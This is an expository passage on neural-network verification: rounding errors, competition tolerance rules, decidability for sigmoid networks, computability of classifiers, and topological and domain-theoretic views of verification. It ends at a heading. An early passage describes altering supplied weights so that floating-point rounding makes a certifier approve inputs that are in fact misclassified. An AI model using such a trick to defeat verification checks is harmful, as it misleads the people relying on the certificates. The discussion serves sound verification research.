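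He then altered the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave fewer digits for the small differences that decide the label. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered classifier for colour photographs, it refuted 370, or 7.9%. Rounding is a more serious risk when somebody else supplies the weights. For honestly trained networks at the usual sizes of change, the risk seems small, though three networks and an incomplete search are limited evidence.

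To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the permitted set, and requires a margin that covers this as well. The check still takes milliseconds per image. It works for ReLU networks but not for sigmoid or tanh, because his theory assumes that computing the activation function adds no rounding error. He proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

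One can also verify the code directly. Eight general-purpose software verifiers, run on the 912 problems in C, gave on average the right verdict on 11% and a wrong one on 3%. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on an ordinary processor, but they used a graphics processor in the 2026 competition. In 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* had already shown how to find counterexamples to the proofs produced by two verifiers.

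### Counterexamples on the boundary

Suppose a network adds three inputs, and its output must not exceed 0.6 when the inputs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Both orders of addition are legitimate, but only the first makes these inputs a counterexample.

Earlier editions of VNN-COMP dealt with such cases by allowing a small tolerance, but this could change what counted as a counterexample. The small network satisfies the specification "for every x from −1 to 1, f(x) is at most 1", and a counterexample would need an output above 1. With a tolerance of 0.0001, any output above 0.9999 would count, including the output at x = 1. One tool could then prove the specification while another refuted it, and the organisers would have to accept both answers.

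Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The organisers check the submitted input with no tolerance, so x = 1.00005 would fail because it lies outside the permitted range. They then run the network on a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software and check the output. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool avoids the penalty for a wrong answer, but its counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. This would happen with x = 1, where the output is exactly 1.

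The rule makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no "implementation-independent notion of validity" for borderline cases. A better choice of reference software could not provide one either, because two correct implementations may round to opposite sides of the limit. The organisers could define the right answer by exact arithmetic, but that answer might be wrong for every program people actually run.

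### Sigmoid, tanh and an open problem in logic

Even with exact arithmetic, it is unclear whether a program could always determine if a network meets its specification. The problem is decidable for ReLU networks whose weights are fractions, because a program only has to check finitely many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs, though this may take a long time. For networks with several layers of sigmoid or tanh, nobody knows whether such a program exists.

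Both functions contain exponentials:

σ(x) = eˣ / (eˣ + 1)

tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a program can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true if it uses only addition, multiplication, comparison, logical connectives, "for all" and "there exists". Whether this is still possible when statements can also use the exponential function has been an open question since the 1950s.

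*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects Tarski's question with verification. One direction of the connection is simple, because y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, and a similar equation expresses tanh. If the answer to Tarski's question is yes, a program could therefore verify all these networks.

For the other direction, they had to express multiplication and exponentials through networks, which can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. Logarithms solve this problem because they turn products into sums. To get a logarithm, Isac and colleagues use a third activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). For x between 0 and 1, let a be the number with σ(a) = x, and b the number with tanh(b) = x. Then:

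a = ln x − ln(1 − x)

2b = ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)

NLReLU(x) = ln(1 + x)

The expression a − 2b + NLReLU(x) now simplifies to ln x. For positive numbers, c = p · q is equivalent to ln c = ln p + ln q, which involves only logarithms and addition. Isac and colleagues build a restricted exponential function in the same way, then use Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie's earlier theorem to extend it to the full exponential function. A verifier that always finished with the right answer on networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU would therefore settle Tarski's question.

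The second direction of the proof needs NLReLU, though, which people rarely use. For sigmoid and tanh alone, the paper shows only that verification is decidable if the answer to Tarski's question is positive, and a negative answer would leave the matter open. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier proof that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

Macintyre and Wilkie answered Tarski's question by showing that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true. Roughly, this conjecture rules out unexpected polynomial equations between numbers and their exponentials. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, reach the same conclusion by showing that, under the conjecture, a particular list of axioms settles every statement in the language. A program could then decide any statement by going through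 all possible proofs until it found a proof of the statement or of its negation. The conjecture remains unproven, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still describes the decidability of the theory as conjectured.

The reason that polynomial equations matter here is that exact ties are hard to recognise. For example, σ(x) + σ(−x) equals 1 for every x. Suppose a verifier has to prove that this sum is at most 1 for x from −1 to 1, using intervals and splitting the input. On a piece from a to b, the first term is at most σ(b) and the second at most σ(−a) = 1 − σ(a), so the bound is

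1 + σ(b) − σ(a)

This exceeds 1 however narrow the piece is, so the verifier never stops splitting. A person can prove the specification with a line of algebra, but a general method would have to recognise every such identity, including those hidden in a deep network. If the limit were 1.01, pieces narrower than 0.04 would be enough, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4.

This is why the open question has little effect on everyday verification. Tools such as α,β-CROWN already prove many specifications that sigmoid networks satisfy with some margin. Isac and colleagues cite a result that computing the range of a network's output to within a fixed error is NP-complete for both sigmoid and ReLU networks. But nobody can guarantee that a verifier will always finish on deep sigmoid networks when no error is allowed.

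### A classifier cannot be continuous everywhere

Networks that output labels have a different problem, whatever activation function they use. It follows from a short theorem in topology.

A space is connected if one cannot divide it into two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. The interval from −1 to 1 is connected. So is the set of all images whose brightness values lie between 0 and 1, because a straight path joins any two of them without leaving the set. But labels are separate, with nothing between "cat" and "dog", so any set of labels counts as open.

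Suppose g is a continuous map from a connected space to a set of labels. Pick any input and call its label c. Let U be the set of inputs with label c, and V the set of inputs with any other label. Both are open because g is continuous. They do not overlap, and together they make up the whole space, so one of them is empty because the space is connected. U contains the input we picked, so V is empty, and g gives every input the label c.

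A classifier that uses at least two labels on a connected space must therefore jump somewhere or leave some inputs without a label. For example, let the small network label x "high" if f(x) is at least 0.5 and "low" otherwise. The label jumps at −0.5 and 0.5. If we leave those two inputs unlabelled, the classifier is continuous on the remaining inputs, but these form three separate pieces. Giving the two inputs a third label, "unsure", would not help, because the theorem also applies to three labels. Cotler and Rezchikov (2024) allow gaps of this kind in *Computational Dynamical Systems*. To describe how a continuous physical system can carry out a digital computation, they read off the digital state with a map that is undefined in some places.

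The theorem also shows that no such classifier can be robust at every input. However small a distance ε is, some input within ε of a jump has a different label from the input at the jump. Specification writers therefore have to choose particular images or regions where they require robustness.

A network's scores are still continuous, and the jump comes from the final step, which picks the highest score. Verifiers avoid this step by proving inequalities between scores, such as "the score for 7 is higher than all the others". Controllers that output a steering angle or a velocity have no such step, so the theorem does not affect them.

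### Why no program can always find the label

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024) examines how this discontinuity affects programs. In the paper's model, a program receives a real number as a sequence of fractions that approximate it ever more closely, and it must produce the right label after reading finitely many of them.

Suppose the program must label x = 0.5 for the small network, and it answers "high" once it knows that x is within 0.001 of 0.5. But 0.4999 fits the same readings, and its correct label is "low". If the program waits for more precise readings, the same problem returns on a smaller scale. Boche and colleagues prove that on a connected region, such as the inside of a cube, a program can compute a classifier exactly only if the classifier gives every input the same label. More generally, they show that a classifier is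 computable if and only if each of its classes is semidecidable among the permitted inputs. A class is semidecidable if some program halts with "yes" for every member of the class but may run forever on other inputs.

They also state that a classifier is not computable if two of its classes come arbitrarily close to each other. This seems too strong. For example, a classifier could label every number between 0 and 2, except 1, as below or above 1. The two classes come arbitrarily close, but a program can read increasingly precise fractions approximating the number until it can determine which side of 1 the number is on. It always finishes, because the number is never exactly 1. Both classes are also semidecidable, so the classifier is computable by the paper's own criterion. Computability depends on whether the permitted inputs include a point on the border. Leaving such points out, as in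 the example with gaps, makes exact classification possible.

Boche and colleagues then ask whether a program could at least flag its wrong labels. They prove that for a non-computable classifier on a connected region, no program can determine for every input whether the label is right. They conclude that, in some settings, AI systems on digital hardware cannot always detect their own errors.

That rules out a perfect flag, but a useful one is still possible. The small classifier could give a label as soon as its readings show that f(x) is more than 0.01 away from 0.5, and ask a person as soon as they show that it is less than 0.02 away. Every input satisfies at least one of these conditions, so the program always finishes, and it never gives a wrong label. Inputs that satisfy both may get either response, depending on the readings, which would be acceptable for most applications.

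### What quantisation restores

Quantisation replaces a continuous range with a finite set of values, such as the 256 brightness levels in a common image file. The resulting grid points are isolated from each other, so every labelling of them is continuous. Boche and colleagues point out that every labelling is also computable, because a program could store the label of each grid point in a table.

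The table works only in theory, because for digit images with 784 pixels and 256 levels per pixel it would need more than 10^1888 entries. Quantisation can even make verification harder. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verifying quantised networks against specifications about individual bits is PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any in NP.

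A program also can't always tell whether rounding an input has changed its label. If the small classifier first rounds x to one decimal place, 0.46 becomes 0.5 and the label changes from "low" to "high". Boche and colleagues prove that when the original classifier is not computable, no program can check for every real input whether rounding preserves the label. This matters if the inputs are physical quantities such as distances, but not if the task was digital from the start, for example if the goal is to label image files and nobody defines a correct label for anything between two files.

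Boche and colleagues find a similar pattern for training. With real-valued weights, no learning algorithm can recover the exact function of every network of a given design from a fixed number of examples. An algorithm can fit the training examples to within a small error, or exactly if the weights and data are whole numbers. But the proof of the approximate result relies on going through possible networks one after another, and Boche and colleagues do not expect the algorithm to be usable in practice.

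### True, but with no margin

The small network's output is at most 1 for every x from −1 to 1, but this depends on the exact value of its weights. Replace the first weight by w:

ReLU(w · x) + ReLU(−x)

At x = 1 the output is w, so the specification is false if w is really 1.000001. By contrast, "the output is below 1.5" remains true for every positive w below 1.5.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. Let M be the largest output over a compact set of inputs. Because the network is continuous and the set is compact, some input reaches M, and M changes only slightly when the weights change slightly. If M is below the limit, sufficiently small changes to the weights keep it there, but if M equals the limit, even an arbitrarily small change may break the specification.

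A program that receives w only as a sequence of approximations can confirm that w is below 1.5 once the approximations are precise enough. But if w is exactly 1, the program can never confirm or refute that w is at most 1, because every approximation also allows values slightly above 1.

A network file contains exact weights, since every finite floating-point number is a fraction. A complete verifier for ReLU networks that uses exact arithmetic can therefore prove that f(x) is at most 1. The proof may no longer apply if somebody later stores the weights at lower precision to save memory. Some specifications also contain rounded constants. For example, a change of 1/255 per colour value has no finite decimal expansion, so a file that gives it in decimals describes a slightly different set of inputs. These differences don't matter if the bound holds by a large enough margin.

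Monotonicity never has a margin, because two equal inputs always give equal outputs. This is why rounding could break it for SoftSign. An engineer could instead require

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′) + 0.001

SoftSign's drop of about 0.00000006 would not violate this version, and so small an error would hardly affect a database that estimates row counts. The stability condition for drones has a similar weakness, because the Lyapunov function V cannot decrease at the target. The competition's ring of states avoids the problem by leaving out a small region around the target, but the proof then doesn't cover the drone's behavior inside that region.

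One can also build a tolerance into a whole specification. Isac and colleagues show how to turn any combination of linear inequalities into the question of whether one output of a slightly larger network can reach zero. For example, "u ≥ 0 and v ≥ 0" becomes

−ReLU(−u) − ReLU(−v) ≥ 0

The left-hand side is zero if both conditions hold and negative otherwise. A verifier with a tolerance of 0.0001 would accept any value of −0.0001 or greater. This differs from allowing a small error in every neuron, and Isac and colleagues leave the relation between the two for later work.

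The effect of a fixed tolerance also depends on the units. If an engineer expresses an output in metres instead of kilometres and multiplies the limit by 1,000, the requirement stays the same. But a value that missed the limit by 0.00005 now misses it by 0.05, and a tolerance of 0.0001 no longer covers it. The numbers alone don't determine how large an error would matter, so whoever writes the specification should choose the tolerance too, rather than leave it to the verifier.

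## Why can an open set stand for a property that can be checked?

A small change to the weights of f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) cannot break the specification "f(x) is below 1.5", but it can break "f(x) is at most 1". The numbers below 1.5 form an open set, and the numbers up to and including 1 do not. In the 1980s the computer scientists Michael Smyth, Samson Abramsky and Steven Vickers developed a reading of topology that accounts for this difference by treating open sets as the properties that a finite observation can confirm.

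### What a measurement can confirm

*Machine Space I* (Faul and Manuell, 2022) explains the idea with measuring devices. Each device has a fixed precision ε and returns a fraction less than ε away from the true quantity x. There is always a device at least as precise as one wants. Suppose x is 1.49 and we want to confirm that it is below 1.5. A device with a precision of 0.1 might return 1.52, which doesn't confirm it. A device with a precision of 0.005 returns a number below 1.495, so x must be below 1.5. Whenever x is below 1.5, some device is precise enough to show it.

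By contrast, no device can confirm that x is at most 1.5 when x is exactly 1.5. The property holds, but every reading allows for x being slightly larger.

A property is confirmable if, whenever it holds, some finite observation establishes it. No observation has to refute it when it doesn't hold. If two properties are confirmable, then so is "both hold", because one can confirm them in turn. This works for any finite number of properties but not for infinitely many. For example, "x is below 1 + 1/n" is confirmable for every whole number n from 1 upwards, but all these properties together mean that x is at most 1, which is not confirmable. "At least one holds" is confirmable even for an infinite collection of confirmable properties, because it is enough to confirm one of them. The negation of a confirmable property may not be confirmable, since "x is not below 1.5" is true but impossible to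 confirm when x is exactly 1.5.

Open sets follow the same rules. The overlap of finitely many open sets is open, the union of any collection of them is open, and the complement of an open set need not be. So if we identify each property with the set of things that have it, the confirmable properties form a topology. (Adding "there exists" to these uses of "and" and "or" gives geometric logic.) nLab's *Smyth's dictionary* extends the translation to other terms:

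| Topology | Computation |
|---|---|
| open set | semidecidable property |
| closed set | property whose negation is semidecidable |
| set that is both open and closed | decidable property |
| compact set | set that a program can search exhaustively in finitely many steps |

The translation in the first row is not exact, because a finite observation may exist that no program can recognise. For each whole number n, take the interval from n − 0.1 to n + 0.1 if the nth computer program runs forever, and take nothing if it halts. The union of these intervals is open, and it contains n exactly when the nth program runs forever. A program that could confirm membership in the union could also confirm that the nth program runs forever whenever it does, and no program can do this for every n. Theorems about computation therefore use effectively open sets, which are unions of intervals that some program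 can list.

### From questions about outputs to questions about inputs

For the small network, asking "is f(x) below 1.5?" is the same as asking "is x between −1.5 and 1.5?" If people can only measure x, they can confirm something about the output only by confirming something about the input. So every confirmable question about outputs must correspond to a confirmable question about inputs. This is the topological definition of continuity, with confirmable questions as the open sets. Faul and Manuell conclude that all physically realisable functions are continuous. A step function that returns 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise is not continuous, because "is the output above 0.5?" becomes "is x at least 0?", which no measurement can confirm when x is exactly 0.

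This conclusion depends on how a program receives its input. A program that reads a 32-bit number has the whole number at once, so it can compute the step function. The argument applies when a network's input stands for a physical quantity that a sensor measures, or when a verifier treats the network as a function on the real numbers.

### A search that ends whenever the specification holds

We can now state what topology contributes to verification. Let K be the set of inputs that satisfy the precondition and U the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition. The network meets the specification if f sends all of K into U. This property is semidecidable under three conditions:

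- f is continuous and effectively given, which means that a program can compute, for any interval I of inputs, an interval F(I) that contains all the outputs. Around any input x there must be intervals I that make F(I) as narrow as one likes.
- U is effectively open.
- K is effectively compact, which means that K is compact and a program can confirm that a finite list of open intervals covers K, whenever it does.

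To prove this, call an open interval I good if F(I) lies inside one of the intervals that make up U. The program searches for good intervals, going through all intervals with fractions as endpoints. After each one it finds, it tests whether the good intervals found so far cover K, and it halts with "yes" if they do. (It runs the tests in parallel, so that one that never finishes cannot block the rest.)

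A "yes" is always right, because every x in K then lies in a good interval, so f(x) lies in U. The program also halts whenever the specification is true. Take any x in K. Since f(x) is in U, it lies in one of the open intervals that make up U. A narrow enough interval I around x keeps F(I) inside that open interval, so x lies in a good interval. The good intervals therefore cover K. Because K is compact, finitely many of them cover it, and the program finds those after finitely many steps.

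For the small network, K is the set of numbers from −1 to 1, and U is the set of numbers below 1.5. Interval arithmetic on the whole of K gives an upper bound of 2, so one interval is not enough. Three of equal length are:

| Values of x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Upper bound on f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1 | 1 |
| −1/3 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 0 to 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

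All three bounds are below 1.5. The true maximum in the middle row is only 1/3, but the imprecise bound is sufficient here. The proof needs open intervals that overlap, so we extend each one by 0.01 at both ends. The bounds rise to 1.01, about 0.69 and 1.01, which are still below 1.5.

The search is only guaranteed to finish if the domain is compact. For example, "f(x) is below 1 for every x strictly between −1 and 1" is true, but the search runs forever. Any interval on which the upper bound for f is below 1 has to end before it reaches 1, so finitely many such intervals always leave a gap near the ends of the domain.

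The theorem explains why splitting the input and computing interval bounds eventually proves every true specification of this kind, whether the network uses ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. The theorem gives no useful limit on how long this takes. For an image with 784 pixels, cutting each pixel's range in half once produces 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

The theorem also doesn't help anyone choose between verifiers. Faul and Manuell distinguish a confirmable property from the "machines" that confirm it, since two machines may halt on the same inputs but work in different ways. For example, a verifier with linear bounds may need fewer pieces than one with interval bounds to prove the same specification. An open set represents the property a verifier confirms but not the work needed to confirm it, and verification research mainly tries to reduce that work.

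### Searching infinitely many sequences

If a program answers a yes-or-no question for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, another program can find out in finite time whether at least one sequence gets the answer "yes". *Seemingly impossible functional programs* (2007), a blog post by Martín Escardó, shows how to do this for the set of all such sequences, known as Cantor space. It credits the first such program to Ulrich Berger in 1990.

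The search program sets the first digit to 0 and chooses the remaining digits by the same method, computing a digit only when the question requires it. If the resulting sequence gets a "yes", the search is over. If not, no sequence that starts with 0 gets a "yes", so the program tries 1 as the first digit. Suppose the question is whether the first two digits are both 1. A first digit of 0 gives "no", so the program switches it to 1. A second digit of 0 also gives "no", so the program switches that to 1 and gets a "yes" without computing the third digit. To check that every sequence gets a "yes", one searches in the same way for a sequence that gets a "no".

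The search ends because Cantor space is compact. A program that answers the question for a sequence halts after reading finitely many digits, so it gives the same answer for all sequences that begin with those digits. The sequences that share a given beginning form an open set. Finitely many of these open sets cover the whole space, so there is some number N such that the first N digits always determine the answer. The search program doesn't need to be given N.

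No such program exists for the whole numbers, although there are far fewer of them. For any given program and any n, we can compute whether the program is still running after n steps, but deciding whether it runs forever would solve the halting problem. Escardó (2008), in *Exhaustible sets in higher-type computation*, proves that every set over which a program can check all cases in this way is compact. He also shows that if certain sets can be searched by a program, so can their products and their images under computable functions.

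These results do not apply directly to networks with real-valued inputs. An interval is connected, so a question about its points that can always be answered yes or no from approximations must have the same answer everywhere. Faul and Manuell therefore extend Escardó's method from decidable to confirmable properties, and from data types to general compact spaces.

One can also define K as compact if adding "for every x in K" to a confirmable property always gives another confirmable property. The theorem about specifications then follows almost at once. "f(x) lies in U" is confirmable because f is continuous and U is open. Since K is compact, "f(x) lies in U for every x in K" is confirmable too. Escardó (2004) states that such one-line proofs are an aim of *Synthetic topology of data types and classical spaces*. However, one still has to prove that the interval from −1 to 1 is compact in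 this sense, which takes the same covering argument as before.

### The search for a counterexample

To confirm that a counterexample exists, a program must search a set on which "there exists" preserves semidecidability. *Spreen spaces and the synthetic* (2023) calls such a set overt and describes overtness as the dual of compactness. The whole numbers are overt, because a program can test 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one with the property. They are not compact, because a program cannot in general confirm that all of them have it.

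The interval from −1 to 1 is compact and overt. Suppose the specification requires f(x) to be at most 0.9 for every x in the interval. The program goes through all the fractions in the interval, computes f for each one more and more precisely, and halts when some value is certainly above 0.9. Fractions are enough because if f(x) is above 0.9 at any x, it is also above 0.9 at all nearby inputs, including some fractions.

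A precondition can make the set of inputs compact without making it overt. For example, Xie and colleagues restricted a specification to images that an autoencoder rebuilds with a small error. If the error must be at most 0.1, a program can confirm that an image with a larger error lies outside the set. But it cannot confirm from approximations that an image with an error of exactly 0.1 lies inside, so it might never find a counterexample among such images. Requiring counterexamples to have an error strictly below 0.1 would avoid this problem, but it would ignore the images on the border.

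Let M be the largest output on K, and let c be the limit. The search for a proof halts if M is below c, and the search for a counterexample halts if M is above c. A program can run both in parallel and stop when either halts. If M equals c, neither search halts, because every approximation of M also allows values slightly above or below c.

### Allowing a small error

Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, change the question slightly so that a program can always answer it. The user chooses a small positive number δ. For the specification "f(x) is below c for every x in K", the algorithm always halts with one of two answers:

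- the specification is true
- the stricter specification "f(x) is below c − δ for every x in K" is false

Sometimes both answers are correct, and the algorithm may return either. For instance, with δ = 0.1 and a limit of 1.05, the small network stays below 1.05 but not below 0.95.

The method covers any statement about computable functions in which "for all" and "there exists" range over bounded intervals. It turns the statement into a number, a, by replacing "and" and "for all" with a minimum, and "or" and "there exists" with a maximum. For the running specification, a is the smallest value of 1.5 − f(x) for x from −1 to 1, which is 0.5. The specification is true exactly when a is positive.

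The algorithm computes a to within δ/4, which is possible because f is continuous and the range of x is compact. If the result is at least δ/2, then a is at least δ/4, so the specification is true. If the result is less than δ/2, then a is less than 3δ/4, so the stricter specification is false. With δ = 0.1, the algorithm must compute a to within 0.025. The small network's output never changes by more than its input does, so running the network on 41 inputs spaced 0.05 apart gives this accuracy. The algorithm finds that a is about 0.5 and returns "true".

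If the user gets the other answer, they can try again with a smaller δ. When the limit is 1.05, setting δ = 0.01 guarantees the answer "true", because the network also stays below 1.04. If the limit is exactly 1, no δ is small enough to produce a proof.

*δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) gives a version closer to what verifiers do. A δ-complete procedure shows either that no counterexample exists or that one exists once the conditions are relaxed by δ. The VNN-COMP 2026 rules include a similar tolerance, but with δ-decidability the user chooses the tolerance, and both answers are exact mathematical statements. That makes δ-decidability a better compromise than a fixed tolerance inside a verifier.

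The gain is largest for functions beyond ReLU. If formulas can combine addition, multiplication and sine, no program can decide the truth of every statement of the form "there exists an x such that…". With a tolerance and bounded variables, the problem becomes NP-complete, even with exponentials. Verifying a deep sigmoid network up to δ is therefore possible in principle, whatever the answer to Tarski's question about exponentials. For the NP-completeness result, Gao and colleagues assume that each expression in a formula is quick to compute, because computing nested functions can take time that grows exponentially with the nesting. A deep network is a nested function, so one would have to check this assumption for the networks in question.

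They also prove that for computable functions in general, neither the tolerance nor the bounds on the variables can be dropped. To see why the tolerance is needed, take any program and add up 2⁻ⁱ for every i such that the program has halted within i steps. The sum can be computed to any precision by running the program for long enough, but it is zero exactly when the program never halts. Deciding whether such sums are zero would therefore solve the halting problem.

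People who rely on numerical methods for proofs probably already assume a margin. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, required checking thousands of nonlinear inequalities numerically. Gao and colleagues believe that the people who worked on the proof implicitly assumed the inequalities held by some margin.

### Classifiers that may give no answer

Crook, Morgan and colleagues apply the theory to classifiers in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*. They add the value ⊥, which means "no answer", so that a classifier can have more than one label on a connected space. A program gives this value by running forever. The small classifier with the labels "high" and "low" would give no answer at −0.5 and 0.5, where f(x) is exactly 0.5.

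They then ask which questions about a classifier and a set A of inputs a program can answer. It can confirm that every input in A gets a certain label if A is compact, and that some input in A does if A is overt. If A is both, it can run the two searches together. They use this to define a test for local robustness, called locallyConstant, which takes an input, a distance ε and a classifier. For x = 0.8 and the small classifier, it works like this:

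| ε | Inputs covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1, because all of them are "high" |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0, because some are "low" |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.1 | no answer, because 0.5 has no label |

A program can compute the number 0.3 to any precision, although it cannot settle whether the classifier is robust at exactly that distance. It can narrow the range from both sides because every smaller distance eventually gives a 1 and every larger one a 0. Crook and colleagues state this as a general result about the largest robust distance, but their conditions seem too weak. Suppose the classifier also gave no answer at the single point 0.7. Distances between 0.1 and 0.3 would then produce neither a 1 nor a 0, so the program could not narrow the range any further than that. The result holds if the unlabelled points occur only where different labels meet.

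Crook and colleagues also treat training as a computable function that takes labelled examples and returns a classifier. They show that if the space of possible examples is compact and overt, a program can confirm that no single additional example would change the label of a given input, or that some example would. The program has to cover infinitely many possible examples, and most verifiers don't address such questions. In one illustration, adding a single point to the training data of a support vector machine, a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a line, moved the line significantly.

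The results apply to any continuous classifier and allow for inputs known only through imprecise measurements. They show which questions have computable answers, but Crook and colleagues write that their procedures are not meant for implementation, and they make no claims about running time. They also acknowledge that for networks built from linear pieces, such as ReLU networks, exact algebra can answer the same kind of question with a definite yes or no, although the computation is infeasible in general.

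### How does one observe a network?

Everything so far depends on what counts as a finite observation. Achilleos and Kyriakou (2026), in *A Topological Framework for Finite Behavioural Observations and Verification*, make this dependence explicit for processes, systems that perform one action after another. Each observation o picks out the set O(o) of processes that are consistent with it. A topological verifier for a property L is a function v that accepts some observations, with v(o) = 1, and rejects the others, with v(o) = 0. It must meet two conditions:

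- Soundness: if v(o) = 1, every process in O(o) has the property L.
- Monotonicity: if v(o) = 1 and O(o′) lies inside O(o), then v(o′) = 1, so a more informative observation never undoes a positive verdict.

The set L of processes with the property is verifiable if each of them satisfies some observation that the verifier accepts. Achilleos and Kyriakou prove that L is verifiable exactly when it is open in the topology that the observations generate. If L is open, each process in L satisfies an observation o for which O(o), the set of processes that satisfy o, lies inside L, and the verifier accepts all such observations. Conversely, if L is verifiable, it is the union of the sets O(o) for the accepted observations, so it is open.

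Different kinds of observation give different topologies. Suppose one drinks machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee, while another takes a coin and then offers only one of the two, at random. Both can produce the sequences "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so an observer who records only sequences of actions cannot tell them apart, but one who also sees which choices are available after the coin can. Achilleos and Kyriakou show that observations of choices generate strictly more open sets than observations of sequences, so people can verify more properties with them.

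Their framework does not deal with neural networks, and its verifier v can be any function, computable or not. To apply its theorem to networks, suppose that the "processes" are networks with one input and that an observation is a finite set of test runs, each of which gives the output at one input to within some precision. The property "f(x) is below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1" is then not open, and no verifier can confirm it from test runs. Any such observation is also consistent with a network whose output has a narrow spike above 1.5 between the tested inputs. The property "f(x) is above 1.5 for some x from −1 to 1" is open, because a single precise enough run can confirm it. This is a topological version of Dijkstra's remark about the limits of testing.

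Now suppose that an observation can cover a whole interval, such as "for every x from 1/3 to 1, f(x) is below 1.1". The specification then becomes open, and three such observations are enough to confirm it. But nobody can make such an observation by watching the network run. Someone who monitors a process sees only what has happened so far, whereas a verifier has all the weights before it starts and derives the observation from them, so a "finite observation" in network verification is a step in a proof.

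The comparison with processes fits better when people can use a network only through an online service and cannot see its weights. They can then observe only test runs, which cannot confirm any bound on the outputs for all inputs in an interval unless they also know something else about the network, such as a limit on how fast its output can change.

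## What does domain theory add to the analysis of robustness?

If interval bounds tighten as the intervals shrink, a verifier that keeps splitting the input range will eventually prove any specification that a network satisfies with a margin. Domain theory is the mathematics of descriptions that tighten towards a limit. Dana Scott used it around 1970 to give meaning to programs in the lambda calculus, a minimal language in which every value is a function. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2022) applies it to neural networks and presents a program that computes how fast a network's output can change as its input changes.

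### Intervals ordered by information

If we know that a number lies between 0 and 1 and then learn that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, we know more about it. The interval domain orders intervals by this kind of information: J is above I, written I ⊑ J, if J lies inside I. The whole number line is at the bottom, and the exact numbers, treated as intervals of zero length such as [0.5, 0.5], are at the top. A sequence of narrowing intervals has a limit, which is their intersection. For example, the limit of [0.4, 0.6], [0.49, 0.51], [0.499, 0.501] and so on is 0.5.

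A map F from intervals to intervals is Scott-continuous under two conditions:

- If J lies inside I, then F(J) lies inside F(I).
- If input intervals narrow to a limit, the output intervals narrow to the value of F at that limit.

Interval arithmetic on the network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) meets both conditions. It takes [−0.1, 0.1] to [0, 0.2] and [−0.01, 0.01] to [0, 0.02]. Each result is twice as wide as the true range of outputs, but still narrows to 0, the exact output at 0, as the input interval shrinks to 0. For a network with several inputs, boxes replace intervals.

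The domain has its own open sets. Restricted to the exact numbers, these are the ordinary open sets of the number line, so they again represent properties that we can confirm after finitely many steps.

### Coverage and convergence

Abstract interpretation requires coverage, meaning that F(I) contains every output the network can produce from I. Coverage alone doesn't guarantee that splitting helps. If we widen every result of interval arithmetic for the small network by 0.1 at both ends, the bounds are still correct. But at x = 1 they give [0.9, 1.1], so no amount of splitting will prove that f(x) stays below 1.05.

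Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish approximations, which only guarantee bounds that contain every possible output, from extensions, which also return the exact output for an exact input. If an extension is Scott-continuous, its bounds converge to the exact output as the input interval shrinks to a point. They show that every continuous function has a best such extension, called the canonical extension, which returns the smallest interval containing all the outputs. For the small network on [−1, 1], the canonical extension gives [0, 1] and interval arithmetic gives [0, 2]. Both are extensions, and their bounds agree in the limit.

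Researchers have described abstract interpretation in terms of domains since at least the 1980s, and the usual interval rules for weighted sums and ReLUs already converge in exact arithmetic. Domain theory adds a condition, Scott continuity, that one can check for each operation separately, because composing Scott-continuous maps gives another Scott-continuous map. It also shows that an implementation can fall short if it uses a fixed number of digits, because it cannot narrow its results beyond its rounding error. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using arithmetic whose precision the user can raise and by rounding every interval outwards.

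Scott-continuity is also a form of robustness. Moggi and colleagues proved in 2018 that a map from compact sets of inputs to compact sets of outputs is Scott-continuous exactly when it tolerates small errors, meaning that any conclusion we can confirm from finite information about the output still holds if we enlarge the set of inputs slightly. A classifier usually fails this condition at the border between two labels. Zhou and colleagues prove that every classifier has a tightest robust version, which may return a set of labels. For the small classifier with labels "high" and "low", this version returns both labels at −0.5 and 0.5, where Crook and colleagues' version gives no answer. Nobody knows whether the tightest robust version is computable in general.

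### A derivative for functions with corners

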